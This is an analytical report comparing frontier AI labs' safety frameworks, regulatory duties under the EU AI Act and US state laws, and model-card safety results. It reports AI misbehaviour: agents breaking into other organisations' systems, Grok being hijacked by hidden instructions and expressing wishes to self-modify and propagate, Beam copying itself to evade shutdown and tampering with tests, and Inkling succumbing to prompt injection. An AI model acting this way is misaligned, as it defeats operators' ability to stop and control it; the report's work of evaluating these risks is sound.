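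The AI Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites an estimate of about 40 for the safety unit in October.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked how labs protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not say who had received the safety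 questions. Mistral was one of several companies that did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The publicly known cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. Over the summer, AI agents from each company broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and made formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, at least in OpenAI's case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

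In November the Commission asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, who want the Commission to move on from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They complain that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. It is still early, but signing has not spared companies from requests for more information. There is no comparable public case yet for xAI or Mistral.

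### What the signatories delivered

By the Seoul deadline in February 2025, xAI had published a draft framework and Mistral had published nothing. Whether a draft meets the deadline is debatable. xAI said in the draft that it planned to issue a revised version within three months, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the finished framework to 20 August 2025, six months after the draft. By then xAI had already released Grok 4, at first without a model card.

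Mistral's record is worse. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, it still had no public safety framework, and it is unclear whether it has published one since. It kept releasing models. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) covered one on 6 October, and its *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) followed on 29 October. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a framework published later cannot affect that model.

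Mistral may have sent a framework to the AI Office privately. That could satisfy the EU Code, if Mistral has a model that falls under the safety chapter, but it would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, under which the company promised to publish. Public remarks by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also do not suggest that a framework is merely delayed. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' negligence, and that Mistral would not slow down. Mistral signed the Paris declaration six weeks later.

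Mistral also discloses little in areas where it has committed to transparency. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data. This may not breach the Code, because much of the documentation under the transparency chapter goes to regulators and business customers. A reader can therefore infer little about what a company makes public from its commitment to transparency.

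Many other signatories also missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the EU Code in November 2025 and listed no framework for Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu. In 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks for GovAI, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not kept the only commitment with a deadline. Meta had a framework even though it had refused to sign the EU Code. An outsider could therefore learn more about which companies had written down their limits by looking for the frameworks than by reading the lists of signatories.

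### How much a signature tells

Companies that signed at Seoul had to do almost nothing on the day, and nine months later they only had to write a document. No signatory is publicly known to have given up a model because of the commitments. Signatories of the EU Code must do more, especially on security and outside evaluation, but the law requires most of that work even from companies that refuse to sign.

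The Seoul signatures are more informative than the first signatures on the Code because of their timing. When xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, no law required either company to have a safety framework, so signing could in principle be evidence of their motives. Companies first signed the Code just as the legal duties began, so those signatures mostly show how a company preferred to comply. Companies can easily withdraw from either. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported about 26 early signatories, but by September 2026 the Commission's list had only 22 names, counting xAI. At least four companies had therefore dropped off, apparently with little controversy.

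A signature at Seoul is therefore close to the "common and easy" marker in the earlier example, and we can infer little from it. A missing signature is more informative, but only if the lab had the opportunity and some reason to sign. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul list counts against it a little. Safe Superintelligence's absence counts less, and Thinking Machines' hardly at all.

Signing a commitment can change what a company does, even when the signature is little evidence of its motives. xAI's draft framework is the best example among the six labs. No law required it, and xAI published it in the month it was due under the Seoul commitments, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. xAI's current framework covers the same four risks as the EU chapter it signed, though by then the company also had legal requirements to consider. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*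 (2025) argued similarly that the Code gives developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

A signature also gives critics a specific commitment to hold a company to. Mistral signed at Seoul, so its missing framework is a broken promise. The Future of Life Institute listed no framework for DeepSeek either, but DeepSeek had not promised one at Seoul. Criticizing labs only for broken promises therefore rewards them for not signing, which is a bad incentive if signing does some good. The institute avoids this problem in its comparison by judging every company against the Code, including Meta and DeepSeek, which never signed it.

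## Written safety frameworks and what they bind a lab to do

The companies that signed at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, but they can write almost anything in them. One lab's framework may require it to hold back a dangerous model, while another's only describes the tests the lab runs. To tell them apart, a reader has to check what each framework requires the lab to do when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

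### What a full framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists parts that published frameworks share, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights against theft, and safeguards on the deployed model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French non-profit SaferAI, set a more demanding standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew it partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed deadly risks for decades.

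By that standard, a lab first lists the harms it fears and explains how it will look for ones nobody has thought of yet. It then states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, so the lab instead needs one sign that a model has become dangerous and another that the safeguards are good enough. A rule combining the two might require that if a model outscores expert virologists at fixing failed experiments, its filters must withstand 99 of 100 attacks by professional testers. If the filters do worse, the lab stops until it has improved them.

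Somebody must also have the power to enforce the rule. The Future of Life Institute's comparison notes that a committee of OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". If a framework doesn't say who has this power, the people who want to launch the model will probably also decide whether the rule applies to it.

### xAI's framework, February 2025 to June 2026

Of the six labs, only xAI has published enough versions to show how a framework changes. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, covered only future models "not currently in development". It listed six tests of biological and hacking skill and gave each threshold as "X%" with an example beside it. The example was 15% for a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models already scored 35.4%. It was 30% for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking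 challenges on which the leading model had already reached 35%.

Those examples look strict because existing models already exceeded them. But it is unclear whether xAI meant a model's raw ability or its score with safeguards on. In the second case, a model could pass by refusing to answer. The draft also proposed testing whether a model valued power or resisted changes to its goals. Those tests are closer to common worries about loss of control than anything xAI has quantified since.

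The draft did not apply to any model that xAI released between publishing the draft and replacing it. xAI says in a data notice attached to its December 2025 framework that training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 began around September 2024. Both were therefore in development before the draft appeared, and xAI released both before replacing it.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, applied to models already in use and set two real thresholds. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions on biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. xAI kept most of the draft's capability tests but set no thresholds for them. For hacking, it relied on training the model to refuse, on the ground that outside assessments had found its models less able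 than a human professional.

The 1-in-20 limit is less reassuring because xAI did not say whether the questions would include attempts to trick the model. If a user rephrased a request 20 times, and each version independently had a 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 64%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and xAI also described separate filters for the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. But it shows why a low average rate on a fixed list of questions doesn't measure how well a model resists people who keep trying.

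xAI also softened what it would do in an emergency. In the draft it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, and "would" shut a system down if running it made a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely. In August both became things it "may" do. It also dropped a sentence from the draft under which safeguards were adequate only if the model stayed within the thresholds, and kept a clause allowing release if the expected benefits outweighed a bad test result. There is a sensible case for that clause. xAI's example was a model with strong hacking skills that might do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. But the clause has no limit on who may use it or when, so it could excuse almost any release.

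The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier models took effect, and states that it complies with that law. xAI kept both thresholds and most of the text. The draft and the August version had focused on events that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The new version adopted the law's broader definition, which covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do the same amount of damage. xAI also promised that before using a model widely inside the company, it would review risks such as the model evading oversight. It also assigned periodic audits to its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, so they check work they are themselves responsible for.

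xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, is mostly a new document, built around the EU Code. In some ways it is stricter. Its rule that risks must be acceptable covers development as well as release, whereas the earlier versions mainly concerned deployment. It promises a full assessment at least once a year, counts state-backed thieves among the attackers its security should address, and no longer includes the clause about benefits outweighing a test result.

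But the published framework no longer includes either numerical threshold. xAI mentions "risk tiers" and thresholds that a model might reach, but doesn't specify them. It describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", without saying who makes it. The EU Code lets companies publish only a summary of their frameworks, so xAI may have given the AI Office figures that the public can't see. An outsider can't tell whether xAI abandoned its thresholds or stopped publishing them.

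| Version | Models covered | Numerical thresholds | If a model fails | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Future models only | Placeholders | Safeguards inadequate, though benefits may outweigh the risk | xAI "would" |
| August 2025 | Current and future models | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted questions; lies under half the time on MASK | Fails the deployment criteria, though benefits may outweigh the risk | xAI "may" |
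| December 2025 | Current and future models | Same two | Same as August | xAI "may" |
| June 2026 | Frontier models | None published | No release unless xAI judges the risk acceptable | xAI "may" |

### An honesty test as the measure of loss of control

For ten months, the only number xAI attached to loss of control was a score on MASK. In this test, a model answers a question asked neutrally, then answers it again under pressure to say something different. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model is counted as lying if it says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally.

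Critics of the August framework soon objected that this has little to do with losing control of an AI. A model that makes false claims about mammoths to sell tickets is arguably too obedient, while the worry about loss of control is that a model will pursue its own goals. A model with hidden goals would also have good reason to behave well in a test. xAI conceded part of this point in the framework, warning that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised that it was being tested.

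The pass mark was also very lenient. xAI's standard required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, which does not count evasions and refusals as lies. A model that lied in 49% of cases and was honest in 1% would have met it. xAI's earlier model Grok 2 had lied in 63% of cases, been honest in only 14%, and done neither in the rest.

In xAI's defence, the rest of the industry had not solved the problem either. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the companies they studied. Most of those companies described research they hoped to do. A threshold that outsiders can check, even a poor one, is in some ways better than an uncheckable good intention, because outsiders can see what happens when a model misses it.

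About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not acknowledge that this broke its own criterion. It argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern because the model was less capable of dangerous things than Grok 4 and people would use it for programming rather than as a general assistant.

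The first half of that argument is reasonable, and the model was probably not dangerous. The second half is odd, because a coding agent that runs commands on a computer is one of the more likely places for a loss of control to begin. The framework also made no exception for weak models or coding models. Four months later xAI published the same limit again, then removed it in June 2026. Dropping a bad test is no great loss. xAI's decision to release the model even though it missed the limit matters more, because this is the only well-documented case of a model from one of the six labs missing a published threshold.

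### Reflection's Open Safety Framework

Reflection assessed its first model, Beam, under its Open Safety Framework. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names four categories of systemic risk: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. The company rated Beam "Limited" in all four. It defines a Limited model as one that, compared with similar open-weight models, does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially increase the threats people face.

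That definition depends mostly on the comparison with similar models. The comparison is a form of the marginal-risk argument, which counts only the risk a release adds to what people can already download. A model could be very helpful to someone building a weapon and still count as Limited if another open model was just as helpful. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead measured risk against a world without other advanced AI.

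The baseline also moves as new models come out. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta released a larger open model the day before Beam's weights came out. If every lab compares its model with the latest releases, the overall risk can climb in small steps while each lab truthfully reports that it added almost no risk. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several other companies that measure risk against their competitors.

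It is unclear what a rating above Limited would lead to, or who at Reflection could block a release. The closest thing to an answer is in a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff Safety Lead*, which describes someone who checks that every release meets the lab's risk thresholds and acts as a "critical gatekeeper". That is more than many frameworks offer, but it is unclear whether this person could overrule the chief executive. Another Reflection advert, *Member of Technical Staff*, describes a safety post that also includes testing for nuclear, radiological and manipulation risks. None of these was among Beam's four categories, so either the framework will soon expand or the company plans to test for more risks than it rates.

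### The other four labs

METR's list of twelve published frameworks, which seems to date from late 2025, includes xAI's but none from the other five labs. Reflection has since begun to use one. Thinking Machines promised a framework, but it was still a plan when the company published its essay on open weights. The company wrote that it believed a safe path existed, "though we have not mapped all of it". This is candid but gives outsiders no threshold to hold the company to.

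Safe Superintelligence has published no framework. It has nothing to release, but most of the danger in its plan would come before release, while it trained a superintelligence and used it internally. A framework would need to cover when the lab would stop training and how it would protect the weights from theft, because those rules would matter sooner than any rule about customers.

Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, and DeepSeek had none in November 2025.

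### How the published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they recorded the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees can see where. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 80% on security and 10% on governance, and another scores the reverse, the ceiling is 80% although each company averages only 45%. Across all the criteria, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median. A company could therefore score far higher by copying what its competitors already do.

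| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse because other industries have long known how to appoint risk officers and run audits. The best existing practice is weakest in risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to analyse AI risks well.

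xAI was among the twelve, so its overall score lay somewhere between 8% and 34%. Some of the detailed findings also apply to it. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Only four described anything like a dedicated executive for risk, and xAI was not one of them. Stelling and colleagues also complain that companies weaken their commitments without explaining why, and that they attach phrases such as "may consider" to important actions like pausing development. xAI's change from "would" to "may" is a good example of both.

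The study has limits, several of which its authors state. They graded what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved personal judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The standard comes largely from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, also an author of this one, so SaferAI was partly grading companies on how closely they followed its own proposal. A score of 18% is best read as a measure of missing detail, not of safety, and the scores don't show that Anthropic is four times as careful as Cohere.

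### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it annually, and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Before they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state.

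Stelling and colleagues note that the framework must also cover a company's internal use of its models. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but they add that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The law mostly requires companies to say what they will do and then do it, and it sets no minimum level of safety for models.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to the Californian law and gave it the same revenue threshold. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

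These laws matter to xAI, which has far more computing power than the other new labs and has belonged to SpaceX since early 2026. They probably do not yet require the others to write a framework, because Safe Superintelligence has almost no revenue, and Reflection and Thinking Machines are unlikely to have had revenue of $500 million in a year.

Beam probably also falls below California's threshold for computing power. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 advanced chips. That may have taken more computing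 than the main run and could have carried Beam past the EU's lower threshold, but probably not California's.

### What a framework signals once the law requires it

When the law requires a safety framework, having one is weaker evidence of a lab's motives. Frameworks have also become easier to write, because companies can adapt a model framework published by METR (2025), which marks which passages come from SB 53 and which from the EU Code.

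A company's written commitments can still be informative when they go beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI (2026) keeps two documents, which makes such commitments easier to identify. In May it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. Its older *Preparedness Framework* still guides its wider approach, including internal practices that go further than the law. These extra practices are better evidence of motive than legal compliance is, as long as outsiders can check that OpenAI follows them.

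SB 53 also makes precise commitments riskier than vague ones. A company that writes "we will not release a model that answers 1 in 20 of these questions" risks a fine if it does so, while one that promises to keep risks "acceptable" is much harder to catch breaking its promise. Suppose the fine is $1 million, and a careful lab has a 5% chance of breaking a precise limit while a careless one has an 80% chance. The expected fine is then $50,000 for the careful lab and $800,000 for the careless one. A costly signal needs this kind of gap, but both sums are trivial to a company that has raised billions, so the fine alone will not separate careful labs from careless ones, though bad publicity may do more.

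The same rule gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the 71.9% result would have looked like a clear violation. Under the June 2026 version of xAI's framework, outsiders would find it hard to show that the same release broke a rule. The framework became less useful for holding xAI to account just as breaking it began to carry a penalty. The timing does not prove that xAI removed its thresholds to avoid that penalty, since it was also rewriting the document to fit the EU Code, and MASK was worth removing anyway.

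Reflection's framework covers less than xAI's, but it is probably better evidence of what the company wants to do, because no American law seems to have required it. The evidence would be much stronger if Reflection set limits that did not change with its competitors' models and named the person who could refuse a release. The framework Thinking Machines has promised could provide similar evidence, but that evidence will be weaker if the company's revenue passes $500 million first, because the law may then require a framework.

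## Model cards and safety tests before release

A lab can write a safety framework before it has a model, whereas a model card describes the safety tests the lab ran on a model it has built. The card's date matters because results published after release come too late for anyone to object beforehand. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". Thinking Machines and Reflection have also published safety results for their first models, while Safe Superintelligence has no model to report on.

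### How long the cards took

xAI was slowest with Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that the model was out without a card and that xAI had not answered when asked if one existed. Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his question. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, at least 34 days after the release.

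| Model | Released | Date on the card or report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 34 days |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | Only the release date | Probably none |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | None, going by the card |
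| Beam | 16 October 2026 (weights) | November 2026 | 16 to 45 days |

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has become faster. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 six days before the date on its card. Six days is short, but California's law requires the largest developers to publish a risk summary before release, and it is unclear whether xAI did that in some other document.

Sources conflict on whether Grok 4.6 had a model card at release. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), since updated to cover Grok 4.6, says the newer model went on the EU market on 12 August, which is also the date on its card. But Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) criticized xAI at about the same time for releasing a second model in a row without a card. Forkast may have missed the card, or xAI may have put it online later than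 the date printed on it. On 17 August, xAI corrected four sets of results, including those on hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. It listed the corrections but not the old figures, so readers can't tell how wrong those were.

Reflection's delay is harder to excuse than a delay of the same length at xAI, because Reflection could not have taken back the weights if a reader had found a serious mistake in the Beam report. However, the report refers readers to a separate model card, so some of the results may have been public sooner.

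### What xAI reported about Grok

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the most informative of the Grok cards about how the model misbehaves. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the several thousand harmful requests in xAI's own collection. It answered 1% to 2% when the requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It did much worse as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. It complied with 30% of the openly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public test. In AgentDojo, another public test, instructions hidden in the material it was reading hijacked it 33% of the time.

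xAI also ran an alignment audit, in which an automated system places the model in staged situations and records what it does. Grok 4.20 sabotaged its users or xAI less often than Grok 4 had. But when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model becoming better at following instructions. The company also disclosed that when it asked Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself and to propagate. That doesn't tell us much about what Grok would actually do, but a company interested only in its image would probably have left it out.

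The card gives a figure for only one of the two numerical limits in xAI's framework at the time. Grok 4.20 met the limit on honesty, which was 50%, by lying in 27% of cases. For the limit on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, xAI writes only that a filter refuses "almost all" direct requests.

The card's biology results are also inconsistent. According to the text, Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about genetic cloning, but in the table the model scored 67% and humans 60%. Grok 4 had scored 45%, so xAI may have copied the sentence from an older card. The error is small, but it is in the section on biological weapons and makes the model look less capable than it was.

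By July 2026, xAI had changed the format of its model cards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe capabilities, and most of it compares the model with rivals at coding and office work. It has no alignment audit. It reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, down from 27% for Grok 4.20 three months earlier. Between the two tests, xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The change is sensible, but xAI did not regrade Grok 4.20 in the same way, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from changes in the model.

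In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on some safety tests and worse on others. It refused 100% of the dangerous requests in the company's biology and chemistry sets, up from about 97%, and complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73%. But it complied with 3.9% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public collection, up from 1.5%, and its dishonesty rate rose to 1.9%.

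With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67% on the virology test where experts average about 22%. xAI says the model's scores on such dual-use knowledge are below the safety thresholds in its framework. The June version of the framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, passes on the company's claim that the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and hacking requests. One of the two, HackerBench, is xAI's own.

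### Inkling: numbers for refusals, words for the rest

Thinking Machines Lab's short *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists three safety scores alongside those of eight rivals. Two come from FORTRESS, a test by the data company Scale AI that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. A high adversarial score means a model resisted the dangerous requests, and a high benign score means it answered the harmless ones. The third score comes from StrongREJECT, scored here so that higher is better.

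| Model | Weights | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
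| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Inkling resisted more dangerous requests than any of the other open models, though only slightly more than Nemotron, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. StrongREJECT has become too easy to show differences between the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ties with Inkling on it despite scoring less than half as much on the adversarial part of FORTRESS.

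Thinking Machines published no figures for many of its safety tests on Inkling. In these tests, the company looked for flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence and the encouragement of delusions, and checked whether the model behaved consistently across text, sound and images. For CBRN weapons and hacking, it used internal tests, external tests and versions of the model with refusals suppressed. For loss of control, it assessed the model's ability to act as an agent, deceive and sabotage. The company writes that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control and that, across all areas, the model added no material risk beyond what other open models already made possible.

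The only safety figures in Inkling's model card are about refusing requests, and outsiders can't check the findings most relevant to catastrophic risk. The card mentions external testing and red-teaming (people trying to make a model misbehave), but it doesn't name the testers or include what each found. According to the card, Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests when users put them indirectly or as role-play. Thinking Machines advises developers to add their own filters.

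The card has no results on attacks that use hidden instructions, the kind that hijacked Grok 4.20. Three or four months later, Reflection reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that such attacks succeeded against Inkling 43% and 45% of the time in two sets of tasks, compared with 3% and 4% for Beam. Adding a short warning to the model's standing instructions cut Inkling's rates to 1% and 5%. Reflection is a competitor and used its own software with a single fixed attack, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But Inkling's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

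### Beam: 40 pages of results

Reflection published far more about Beam than Thinking Machines did about Inkling. Its main result comes from its own set of 1,500 human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm. In about half of them, the user tries to work around the model's refusals. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. Redirecting means offering other help, such as how to get support, instead of what the user asked for.

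Beam handled clear-cut requests most reliably, turning away 95% of the plainly harmful ones and answering 88% of the plainly harmless ones. It answered only 71% of harmless requests that sounded risky. Reflection also ran it on 100,000 real user prompts, and it refused or redirected 3.4% of them. Most people would therefore seldom notice its caution, although someone with a legitimate question about poisons might.

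Reflection designed the main test, used it to follow Beam's progress during training, and rewarded Beam in training under a similar scoring rule, so Beam had an advantage on it. SecureBio's BioTIER test is more independent. Beam refused 65% of the high-risk biology requests in BioTIER, compared with 83% of the requests about biological weapons in Reflection's test. The questions differ, so the gap might have causes other than Beam's advantage. Beam still ranked second of 13 models on the SecureBio questions.

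The evidence behind Reflection's four "Limited" ratings for Beam is uneven.

| Category | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Practical virology, 107 questions | 52%; experts scored 21% |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, 100 questions | 61%, the highest of 13 models; the median expert scored below 31% |
| Chemical weapons | 408 multiple-choice questions | 62%; the models ranged from 59% to 78% |
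| Loss of control | 320 staged audits | No resistance to shutdown and no weakening of oversight, but some tampering with tests and unauthorised copying |
| Hacking | 50 challenges | 9 of 14 easy ones solved, about half of the 21 medium ones, and not the single expert one |

Beam's biology rating depends on other open models knowing about as much as it does, and partly on a small trial with people. Its knowledge is plainly not limited in the ordinary sense. In the trial, twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. An expert scored nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans at zero. The Kimi group had the higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of its total.

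Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but admitted that the trial was too small for statistical significance. Even with that caveat, the conclusion is a little strong, because a trial of this size could easily miss the danger. If a model could substantially help one novice in 20, a group of ten would include no such person 60% of the time (0.95^10). Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

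The loss-of-control results are more worrying than the rating suggests. Reflection tested whether Beam would keep itself running without permission ("unauthorised persistence") in three scenarios, with 20 audits each. It reports a violation rate of 30%, with every violation in one scenario. Reflection discarded some audits as invalid, but if it discarded about the same number from each scenario, Beam broke the rule in roughly 90% of the remaining audits in that scenario.

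In that scenario, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself elsewhere so that the copy could finish. It did this without telling anyone, and it had typically acknowledged beforehand that such copying was not allowed. Reflection points out that Beam was trying to complete the task rather than to survive. That goal is somewhat reassuring, but it may not matter to operators who need a model to stop. Some rival models did score zero, but only because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

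### Mistral and DeepSeek

Outsiders can learn about DeepSeek's models from its competitors, who can download and test them. In Reflection's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or redirected 24% of harmful requests about biological weapons, V4 Pro 44%, and the newer V4.1 Flash 60%. All three rates were well below Beam's. But when a simulated malicious user tried to lead the models into harmful actions over a long task, V4.1 Flash complied 4% of the time, the lowest rate of the 13 models, compared with 15% for Beam. DeepSeek's models seem to be getting safer in these respects.

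Neither Reflection nor Thinking Machines included a Mistral model in its comparisons. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' tests, covers DeepSeek's R1 but also omits Mistral. People choosing between open models therefore have less information about Mistral's, though these omissions don't show that Mistral skips safety tests.

### Why nobody can rank the labs by these numbers

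Grok's 99% against Beam's 88.9% doesn't show that Grok is safer, because xAI and Reflection each wrote their own requests, and one set may be much harder than the other. They also grade answers differently. Reflection's judge fails a model for answering a harmful request at all, even vaguely and without the dangerous details, and xAI's grader may be more lenient.

Tests with the same name can also differ. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Reflection's Beam scored 52%, but xAI included questions with images, while Reflection used only the text questions from a July 2026 release.

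xAI's own cards contain a striking example of how much the set-up matters. In July, the company gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because the model refused every task. In August, it gave the same model 78% on the same test, having taken the figure from Anthropic's own results without safeguards. The first number is about refusals and the second is about ability, and neither is wrong. A reader who saw only one of them would get a very odd idea of the model.

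Even on a shared test, the ranking depends on whether answering dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones is considered the worse mistake. In the FORTRESS results in Inkling's model card, Claude Fable 5 has by far the best score on adversarial requests and by far the worst on benign ones.

| Model | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total mistakes | Total if a dangerous answer counts ten times |
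|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.0 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 84.9 |
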